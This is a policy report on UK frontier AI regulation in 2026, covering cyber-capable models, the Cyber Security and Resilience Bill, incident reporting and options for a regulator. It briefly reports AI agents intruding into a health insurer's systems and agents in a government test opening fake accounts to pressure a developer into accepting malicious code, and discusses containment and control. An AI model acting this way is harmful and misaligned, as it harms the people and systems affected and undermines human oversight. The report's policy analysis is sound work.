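When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the immediate concern was what attackers could do with such a model. The government warned businesses that AI could now find and exploit software flaws faster than ever before, according to IoT Insider. Officials estimated that AI capability was doubling roughly every four months. Anthropic had restricted the model to defensive work, which gave organisations some time to prepare.

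Financial regulators already had the powers they needed to make banks prepare for cyberattacks. Banks must identify their most important services, set a limit on how much each can be disrupted, and show that they can stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. These rules apply however an attacker gets in. Mythos-class models speed up attacks, and a bank that takes weeks to repair a known flaw is in much greater danger if attackers can exploit it within hours.

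The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, provides much of the practical advice and helps organisations deal with serious attacks. It isn't a regulator and can't fine companies that ignore its advice. It also advises AISI on the design of its cyber ranges.

On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network Mythos Preview took over in April, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers should find it much harder to get help with such attacks.

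The NCSC responded the same day by telling organisations to reassess their risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In November, its chief had already predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). AISI's tests can therefore influence how a bank or water company protects itself even when they don't change the model. A sector regulator can then press the organisations it oversees to act on the NCSC's advice.

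### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems Regulations have required operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure to protect their computer systems. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own sector.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to data centres and to managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT. It would cover foreign companies that provide these services in the UK, as Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* points out. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if an incident affecting its systems could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or daily life.

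An organisation covered by the Bill would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. The duty would cover some incidents that had compromised a system's security but not yet interrupted a service. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would also have to tell the customers likely to have been harmed.

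The Bill was close to becoming law by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The Bill's measures will take effect in phases after it becomes law, as ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains.

Whether the Bill would cover a frontier developer depends on what the developer does in Britain:

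| Developer's activity | Would the Bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training or releasing a model | Not by itself |
| Running a data centre in the UK | Yes, if the data centre is large enough |
| Selling cloud services in the UK | Yes, for most large providers, which the 2018 rules already cover |
| Supplying a model to an essential service | Possibly, if a regulator designates the developer as a critical supplier |

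A developer could therefore have to protect its British data centre yet still be free to release a dangerous model it had trained in California.

### The plan for AI incidents

On 12 October, Narayan said the government would look at using the Bill and the wider regime to deal with AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists what the government would consider, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. The NCSC and AISI would also work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

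Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like a recent healthcare breach in Australia (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In that breach, an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the public did not learn of it for months.

The Medicare case shows a weakness in the 24-hour rule, because the deadline runs from when the affected organisation learns of the incident. If an agent entered a British hospital's network unnoticed, the hospital would have nothing to report, and the ordinary reporting duty would not require the developer to tell anyone, even if it had found the intrusion in its own records. In Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued that compulsory reporting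 will achieve little unless somebody monitors agents in real time. She also said its success would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident".

A duty to report near misses would cover cases that ordinary incident rules might not. In AISI's test in July, for example, a stranger rejected the malicious code before it did any known damage. A regulator that learned of such cases could act before one caused harm. But the duty would have to apply to the developers and testers who run the agents, because the intended victim may never know what nearly happened.

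The government tabled an AI amendment to the Bill on 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech. The amendment's stated aim was to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government would then consult industry and make secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers set under an Act.

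Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment goes much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. She argues that a developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. This would be a much more direct power over developers than any infrastructure regulator has had. It would still depend on a connection to an essential service, and the later regulations would determine much of its practical effect.

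Smith opposes the change, and she has a strong argument that it received too little scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine a power over some of the world's largest companies. She also fears that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research showing that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain therefore can't take access for granted, but the figures don't show how developers would respond to a duty limited to essential services.

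### Using frontier models to defend government systems

The government is also using frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems. In the first of two pilots, specialists from AISI and the NCSC joined staff from nine government organisations at weekly events to search the code that departments publish. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes 407 findings, some of which could have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run commands on a government system. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

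One flaw affected a code repository that supported an important digital service. A stranger could have made an automated system run commands of their choosing by posting a carefully written comment on a proposed change. That could have revealed the system's credentials and allowed the attacker to alter the service's code.

The month's work cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who checked the results. The models produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, so one team used a chain of six AI agents, each challenging the previous one's work, and then had a person check what was left.

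The pilot also suggested that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. With a well-designed process, many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. This is reassuring for the UK government, which has seen the US government restrict access to the best American models, but it also means that attackers may not need the best models.

The Cabinet Office says the two pilots together helped to find and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities. Departments already knew about some of the first pilot's findings and had other protections in place, so the total isn't a count of new ways into government systems that AI discovered. Narayan also said in October that the average time to fix a known weakness had fallen from 50 days to eight, but he credited a central monitoring service, not the pilots.

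Narayan put himself, the security minister and the cyber minister in charge of expanding the work, and said a National Cyber Action Plan would follow "soon". The first phase of the first pilot used public code, which departments could share with AI companies after little extra review. The next phase will include unpublished code, which is more sensitive, and departments will have to decide how much of it a foreign developer's model may process.

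## Why has the UK not passed a frontier AI law?

Three governments since 2023 have accepted that the most powerful models may eventually need binding rules, but none has introduced a bill devoted to these models. Rishi Sunak's government said it was too early to legislate. Keir Starmer's government promised a law and then put it off, and Andy Burnham's government wants other countries to agree on common principles first.

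### Sunak: too early to legislate

Sunak's government set out its policy in March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In their own fields, existing regulators would apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge harmful decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers feared that new duties would burden businesses and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. They expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of the principles, if experience showed this was necessary.

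The white paper came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ministers discussed large language models in it, but judged that rules specific to them would be premature and might discourage companies from developing or using AI. As a result, the plan largely left out the developers of general-purpose models.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined that problem in its inquiry into large language models and published its report on 2 February 2024. The committee is best known there for criticising the government as too preoccupied with safety and at risk of missing the economic benefits. It also advised against extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was still too uncertain.

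But the committee wanted more compulsory measures than that summary suggests. It asked the government to publish warning signs of catastrophic risk and to plan compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. It found that regulators differed widely in their resources and powers, and recommended giving the main ones a standard set of powers to obtain information about AI systems, examine those systems and impose meaningful penalties. It also warned ministers not to let the largest developers shape the rules to suit themselves.

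Four days later, the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the existing approach and gave regulators £10 million to build expertise. But it now said that every country would need to legislate on AI once governments understood the risks better, and that the first British duties would probably fall on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

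The response also explained what would persuade ministers to act. They would have to conclude that existing protections were inadequate, that existing legal powers could not fix the problem, and that they could not rely on every relevant company to carry out its voluntary commitments. They would also need to find a measure that would reduce the risk without causing much other harm.

By those conditions, the case for a law is much stronger now than in 2024. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, and no regulator could have stopped either release. The last condition is harder to meet, because ministers still have to decide which duty would make people safer. Sunak's government lost the general election in July 2024 before it had to make that decision.

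### Starmer: a promise, then delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, committed the government only to seek to establish the appropriate legislation. The list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was more definite that November, when he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body. The Guardian later reported that Labour had planned a short bill that would have required developers of large language models to hand them over for testing. This plan came closer than any other so far to making AISI's existing work compulsory.

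The government postponed the bill at least twice. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had expected to publish it before Christmas 2024 and would now wait until at least the summer. The sources said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit. The British government said the declaration lacked clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

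In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, after a long fight in Parliament over whether developers could train models on creative work without permission. A wider bill could have satisfied more critics, but it tied the relatively simple question of testing to the bitter dispute over copyright. Kyle left the job that September without having introduced a bill.

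Work on compulsory testing before release lapsed in Starmer's last months in office, according to a Guardian report of 18 September 2026. By then the government had legislated against some specific harms, such as AI-generated intimate images. It could define those harms and say who was responsible for them, which is much harder for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

### The argument for expertise over law

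Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July 2026. Burnham took over shortly afterwards and kept him in the role. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records his exchange with the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard, who asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal right to test models before release.

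Narayan replied that the result was what mattered, and that a law was only one possible way to achieve it. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had gained pre-release access to models by passing a law. He said Britain was the only such country with that access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had gained this access by building an institute the companies found useful. He saw no good reason to replace a working method, but was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for AISI.

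Maynard doubted that it was working so well. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop a release, but added that it could not stop powerful open models from China either, so it had to become more resilient to models it could not contain.

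Narayan's argument about China is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but a weaker reason not to require it, because a law covering only companies that sell closed models in Britain would still cover many of the most capable models. His argument about results depended on Britain continuing to get them, but in the same session he described AISI's access as "very tenuous", and within two months Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

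The committee also asked about *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report that warned AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harm if governments did not intervene. Narayan said that the existential scenario was fairly unlikely but that he took it very seriously because the harm would be so great. He wanted the government to respond by studying the models, investing in AI and strengthening the country's defences.

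### Burnham's first months

The new government came under pressure to go further almost at once. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government told them this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law the same month. It credited the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security, but said the government's approach to AI had focused on the benefits for growth.

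*Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on 22 September that Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for compulsory measures before release.

The next day Narayan replied to Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee and had written to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) denied having sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", including a law, but did not commit to any of them. He enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

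Narayan's speech of 12 October was a little firmer. He promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary, but did not say what would make a law on frontier models necessary. He also argued that the spread of open models meant Britain could not act as "an isolated island", which anticipated the international policy Burnham announced the following month. A few days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

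### AISI's warning

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors were highly uncertain how far this would go. They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

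De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. Their evidence also included figures from the companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Anthropic had estimated that AI led 26% of its AI research and development, and OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

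On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He added that self-improving AI seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) presents this as his own comment, though The Straits Times attributed it to AISI. Burnham also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

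In their letter, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*. Sunak's ministers had planned to legislate once they understood the risks better. If AISI is right, a government that waits for clear evidence may not have time to pass a law and set up a body to enforce it before the danger arrives.

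The warning doesn't specify what the law should require. If nobody has a reliable method for controlling a much more capable model, Parliament can't order developers to use one. It could still require them to report what they are doing, let outsiders check it, or stop at a certain point.

### The four principles and the Manchester Compact

Burnham told the committee that he wanted countries to agree on four principles:

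1. **Control:** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency:** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification:** Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. They might work inside the companies.
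4. **AI for good:** Developers should aim for public benefit, such as in science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Leaders would agree to it at their summit in November 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami and hands the presidency to Britain.

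The principles are too general to be rules. Burnham did not say how quickly a developer would have to report an incident, which models the experts would check, or what would happen if they found a serious problem. The G20 can't make law, so companies would have a legal duty to follow the compact only if a government then passed a law requiring it.

Burnham had spoken on 28 November to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in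 Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit any company to accepting a particular rule. Byrne said he had asked because Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company was using AI to keep AI safe.

The US government may be harder to persuade. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham called for common standards at the same meeting (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Burnham has since adopted the word "guardrails", which he credits to Trump. A compact might have to be very loose for Trump to sign it, but without the US it would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based.

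When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit. He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers add some new requirements, did not fully deal with the wider problem.

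There is a sensible case for this order. Developers would find one set of standards easier to follow than twenty, and Britain has more influence over what other countries do if it hasn't fixed its own rules. But Britain could pass a narrow law now and amend it later. Waiting lets other governments affect when British law changes, even though Burnham's advisers have warned him that there may be little time.

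### Which explanations does the evidence support?

**Growth** has influenced all three governments. Sunak's ministers wrote it into the title of their white paper, and Starmer's ministers sought investment and public services from the companies they had promised to regulate. Ministers also increased AISI's budget throughout, which let them act on safety risks without placing a duty on any company.

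**Relations with Washington** mattered too, though the evidence is less direct. Unnamed Labour sources claimed that Starmer's government delayed its bill to stay in step with Trump. Narayan made a related point on the record in July, when he told MPs that the absence of frontier companies based in Britain did "limit the policy space". Ministers had an obvious reason to avoid a confrontation, because Britain needs American companies for access to models and in September also needed the White House's consent.

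**Changes of government and minister** interrupted work on a law. An election ended Sunak's plans five months after his government had set out its conditions for a law. Kyle left before introducing the bill he had promised, and Burnham broke up the department responsible for it. These changes explain some of the delay, but Starmer was in office for two years, and a government that gave the bill priority could have passed it in that time.

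The longest-lasting reason is **doubt about what to legislate**. Ministers first favoured principles for regulators, then a short bill on testing, then a comprehensive bill that included copyright, and now international standards. Parliament has not settled the question either. The Lords committee opposed a broad law on language models, the human rights committee wanted one covering all AI, and the BIST Committee has since made its own proposals.

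Other explanations go beyond the evidence. Developers have good access to ministers, but the published accounts do not show that any company secured a particular delay by lobbying them in private, and some people in the companies are now asking governments to intervene. The reports of how AISI regained access in October do not show that Britain promised not to legislate in return. The work on compulsory testing may have lapsed because Starmer was losing power, because Washington objected or because officials could not make it work. The timing fits the first explanation but does not prove it.

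### What is promised, and what is not

The government has not promised a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing, though it has promised several other measures that will affect frontier AI.

| Measure | Position after 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promised, with an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should be covered |
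| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister | Announced |
| AISI proposals for international standards | Promised before the Miami G20 meeting |
| Manchester Compact | Promised as a goal for the 2027 presidency; depends on other governments |
| Another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services | Announced in the Budget |
| Dedicated AI bill | Under consideration, after international principles; no timetable |
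| Legal basis for AISI's access to models | Not ruled out in July 2026; no proposal since |
| New regulator for AI | Not promised; the government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators |
| Ban on superintelligence | Rejected in September 2026 |

The government rejected a ban before AISI gave its warning, and Burnham has since said that humans must "always retain control" of AI. Those positions are compatible only if developers can build much more capable systems and still control them. AISI has told him there is no reliable evidence that current methods will be good enough to control such systems. For now, the government is offering developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

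## What powers would a frontier AI law contain, and who would hold them?

Twelve days before Burnham announced his four principles, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These include the lack of any public limit on acceptable risk and of any power to stop a release.

The committee's case for filling them is partly economic. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, but argues that people and businesses won't adopt a technology they don't trust. Sunak's ministers had feared that new duties would discourage companies from using AI. The committee thinks recent incidents have already damaged trust, and that better control of the risks would help AI spread.

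Parliament could fill each gap in several ways. The duties below illustrate what a developer might have to do, but the committee did not draft them as clauses.

### Before release

Under the Seoul commitments, each developer decides which risks are intolerable. The committee wants the government to decide instead, advised by researchers and answerable to Parliament. A developer would then have to measure its model against a public limit rather than its own.

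Such a limit is hard to write. Suppose the law restricted any model that could take over AISI's simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. It would not have restricted the April version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts, but would have restricted the newer version, which succeeded in six. Chance could explain that difference. The law would need to specify the number of attempts and the computing power allowed, or leave those details to rules that officials can update. The limit might also become outdated quickly. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

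**Access to models** is voluntary, and the committee wants an Act of Parliament to create a power to require it. A simple right to "access" would achieve little, because a company could comply by giving AISI the ordinary customer version the day before launch. To match what AISI now negotiates, the law would have to cover versions without safeguards and the model's chain of thought, and set a minimum number of weeks for testing.

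Access to a model isn't enough to check everything the company says about it. A tester can measure how well the model hacks, but can't learn from it whether thieves could steal its parameters or whether the company monitors all of its agents. **Independent verification** would therefore require companies to open their records, and perhaps their offices, to outsiders. Developers already hire outside evaluators, but decide what those evaluators see and can limit what they publish.

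The committee also wants **controls on training and internal use**, including enforceable containment rules. British law has no such rules for frontier models. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 came from badly designed experiments and that rules on public release would not have prevented them. The paper says the models had not been released, which is wrong for Mythos 5. Its main point stands, because the agents did the damage during tests, not while working for customers.

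MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. These protocols might include the changes AISI made after its own incident, such as live monitoring of agents. A developer might also have to notify a regulator before giving a new model to its own staff.

The last gap before release is that developers have no duty to provide **safety evidence**. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its first short document on the model 22 days later. A law could require a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This would shift the burden of proof about whether a model should go on sale from officials to the company.

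A regulator could accept a safety case without declaring the model safe. It could say only that the company had given good evidence that the risks it examined were below the legal limits. AISI has long refused to declare models safe, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

### At release

The committee wants a general **power to restrict or halt** deployment, which nobody in Britain has. Restricting a model may be more useful than halting its deployment, because a model that is too dangerous for the public can still help people who defend computer networks. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and a regulator with this power could make a less cautious company do the same.

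Health and safety inspectors can already order a business to stop an activity that risks serious injury, and the order normally stays in force while the business appeals. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from releasing a model while a tribunal considered the appeal. But a mistaken order could cost the company a great deal, so the tribunal would have to decide within days or weeks.

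**Open-weight models** need stricter treatment because a stop order can't work once people have downloaded the parameters. The committee calls for stronger safeguards before parameters are irreversibly released. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered approach, in which a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context determine how openly a company may share it. For instance, a company might first offer the model online, then share the parameters with vetted researchers, and publish them only if the safeguards withstood attempts to remove them.

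Many capable models would fail that last test, because users can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The rule would also restrict a British developer more than a Chinese one. For foreign open models, stronger defences may do more good than a release rule.

### After release

**Incident reporting**, which is still voluntary for frontier developers, would probably be the easiest duty to introduce. It would have to cover whoever runs the agents, including AISI, as well as the organisations those agents attack.

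There is some expert support for starting with incident reporting. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. Incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release stood out. The survey measured what experts expected to work, not how well the measures worked in practice, and several of its authors worked for organisations that study or campaign on AI risk.

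The committee also found **liability and redress** inadequate. Suppose the maintainer in AISI's July test had accepted the malicious code and thousands of users had lost their data. They might have had to prove that AISI, which opened the internet connection, or Anthropic, which trained the model, had been careless, and each could have blamed the other. Britain's strict rules on defective products may not help, because it is unclear whether they cover software supplied online. Parliament could make developers pay unless they proved that they had taken proper precautions. That would also address the human rights committee's complaint that developers push liability on to their customers.

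Officials may never hear about some dangers unless an employee tells them. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns, and MPs put their evidence to the companies' current representatives the same day. Whistleblowers in Britain have some legal protection when they disclose a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. But an employee who reveals that a company has broken a voluntary promise may not qualify, because the promise creates no legal duty. New legal duties on developers would therefore also protect employees who report breaches of them, although an engineer in California might still fall outside British employment law.

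### Specific rules or a duty to prevent harm?

The committee thinks that five approaches may be necessary together:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights that give people protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The hardest choice is how much to rely on specific rules rather than a general duty. A specific rule requires a particular action, such as giving AISI a model six weeks before launch, so the company and the regulator can both easily tell whether the company has complied. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a specific rule about it. Before July, few legislators would have thought to write one about agents that open fake accounts to put pressure on a software developer.

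A general duty covers dangers nobody has listed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer facing prosecution must show that it could not reasonably have done more. Under a similar AI law, Anthropic might have had to show that it took reasonable care over how Mythos 5 would behave on a long task, even without a specific rule against fake accounts.

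A general duty has a serious weakness for frontier models. If AISI is right that no known method makes a model fully reliable, a developer could comply fully by taking every reasonable precaution and still release something dangerous. Only a limit on acceptable risk, backed by a power to stop developers who exceed it, deals with a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove. A general duty is better suited to dealing with careless companies, and specific rules can ensure that officials get the information they need to judge whether developers have met the duty and stayed within the limit.

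Among the other approaches, digital rights would help someone whom a model had unfairly rejected for a job, but would do little to stop a cyberattack. Criminal law can punish people who misuse a model, but only if the police can find them. An international convention could cover developers that British law can't, so the committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure one in 2027.

The committee wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, and says that regulation will have to become more flexible. Narayan similarly told another committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI, according to a UK Parliament transcript. An Act could set out the duties and let ministers update the technical limits, but Parliament would then have less control over some of the most important parts of the law.

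### Who should hold the powers?

If ministers set the limits on risk, somebody else still has to obtain the models, test them and enforce the rules. The table compares four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Developers' willingness to share | Speed | Accountability to Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI with legal powers | Strong from the start | Weak while AISI is part of the Cabinet Office | Could fall if testers can also punish | Fastest | Weak now, but an Act could improve it |
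| New regulator, separate from AISI | Depends on AISI at first | Strong if an Act protects it | Companies could stay open with AISI | Slowest | Strong if the Act requires it |
| Wider powers for existing regulators | Strong in their own fields, limited on frontier models | Already established | Companies already answer their legal demands | Fairly fast, but they would have to coordinate | Established, but divided |
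| Approved private assessors | Good, but few firms can do the work | Doubtful if developers choose and pay them | Good, under confidentiality contracts | Fast once approved | Only through the public supervisor |

**Giving AISI legal powers** would be the simplest choice. It already has the staff, tests and computer networks, and Peter Kyle planned something close to this in 2024. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed that the United States do the same by turning its testing institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department.

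But AISI gets more from companies than a legal demand might produce. OpenAI's staff met AISI's testers about once a week and showed them unfinished safeguards. They might have been more guarded if the testers could have fined OpenAI for what they saw. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. The committee wants to protect and strengthen this voluntary cooperation as well as add legal powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

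AISI also runs dangerous experiments. If it enforced containment rules, it would have to punish companies for the kind of failure it had itself in July, or judge its own conduct.

**A new regulator** could avoid this conflict by enforcing the rules while AISI remained a laboratory. Britain does something similar in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, partly so that people will speak openly to the investigators. The separation would be incomplete, because the regulator would need to see any AISI findings it relied on. The law would have to state which findings AISI must pass on and which a company could share in confidence.

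A new AI regulator would take time to set up. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but the first duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025, even though Ofcom already existed and had been preparing. The new regulator would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as AISI and the developers.

The regulator's size would depend on the duties Parliament gave it. One ControlAI design would require licences for data centres and cloud providers operating above 10^17 calculations a second, and for developers who build applications on a licensed model. Roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed, so the regulator would have to license far more organisations than the handful that train frontier models. If the law covered only frontier developers, the regulator would need far fewer staff.

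**Existing regulators** have legal independence and experience of enforcement. Narayan argued in April that Britain should regulate most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. This approach suits a hiring tool or a medical device. A peer from the previous government made a related case in June, opposing a single AI regulator and supporting shared principles that each regulator would balance against its duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

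But a frontier model has no single point of use, and the most serious decisions come before anyone uses it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told a parliamentary committee in published evidence that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules apply to developing, hosting or selling AI. Parliament could give Ofcom or the Information Commissioner powers over development, but either would have to build most of the expertise that a new regulator would need.

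**Private assessors** could add capacity quickly. Companies such as Apollo Research already test models before release, and the committee hopes Britain can export AI assurance services. Private assessors could also supply the independent experts that Burnham suggests having inside AI developers.

Developers would have an incentive to choose lenient assessors, though, and assessors might be lenient to win another contract. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, found that manufacturers had manipulated safety tests of building materials and that certification bodies had failed to protect the public. A public supervisor could reduce this danger by choosing the assessor for each model, paying it from a levy on developers and receiving its full report before the developer could redact anything.

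The strongest arrangement is probably a separate regulator that relies on AISI for the hardest tests and on supervised private assessors for routine checks. This would keep the power to punish developers away from the testers they need to trust. It would also take the longest to set up, so Parliament might first give ministers a narrow power to make developers give AISI access, and later transfer that power to the regulator.

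### AISI's accountability to Parliament

MPs had trouble arranging even a meeting with AISI in 2026. The Business and Trade Committee asked for one in July, as part of its inquiry into AI and the workforce, and received no confirmation until early September. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told Henry de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied in Narayan.

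AISI may have had reasons for the delay. In July Burnham was breaking up its department, and its own test went wrong at the end of the month. But those events also made the meeting more important. AISI gave evidence to MPs on 13 October, after a delay of about three months and a public complaint.

The reorganisation has made it less clear which MPs should hold AISI to account. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, but both the committee that formally examines the business department and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee take an interest in it. As an office within a department, AISI answers to Parliament mainly through ministers, who have declined to tell MPs which models it receives.

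In 2024 the Commons science committee criticised the lack of transparency about the institute's results. According to WiredGov's summary of its report, the committee also recommended that the government name developers that had refused access and report their reasons to Parliament. Ministers could take both steps without a law.

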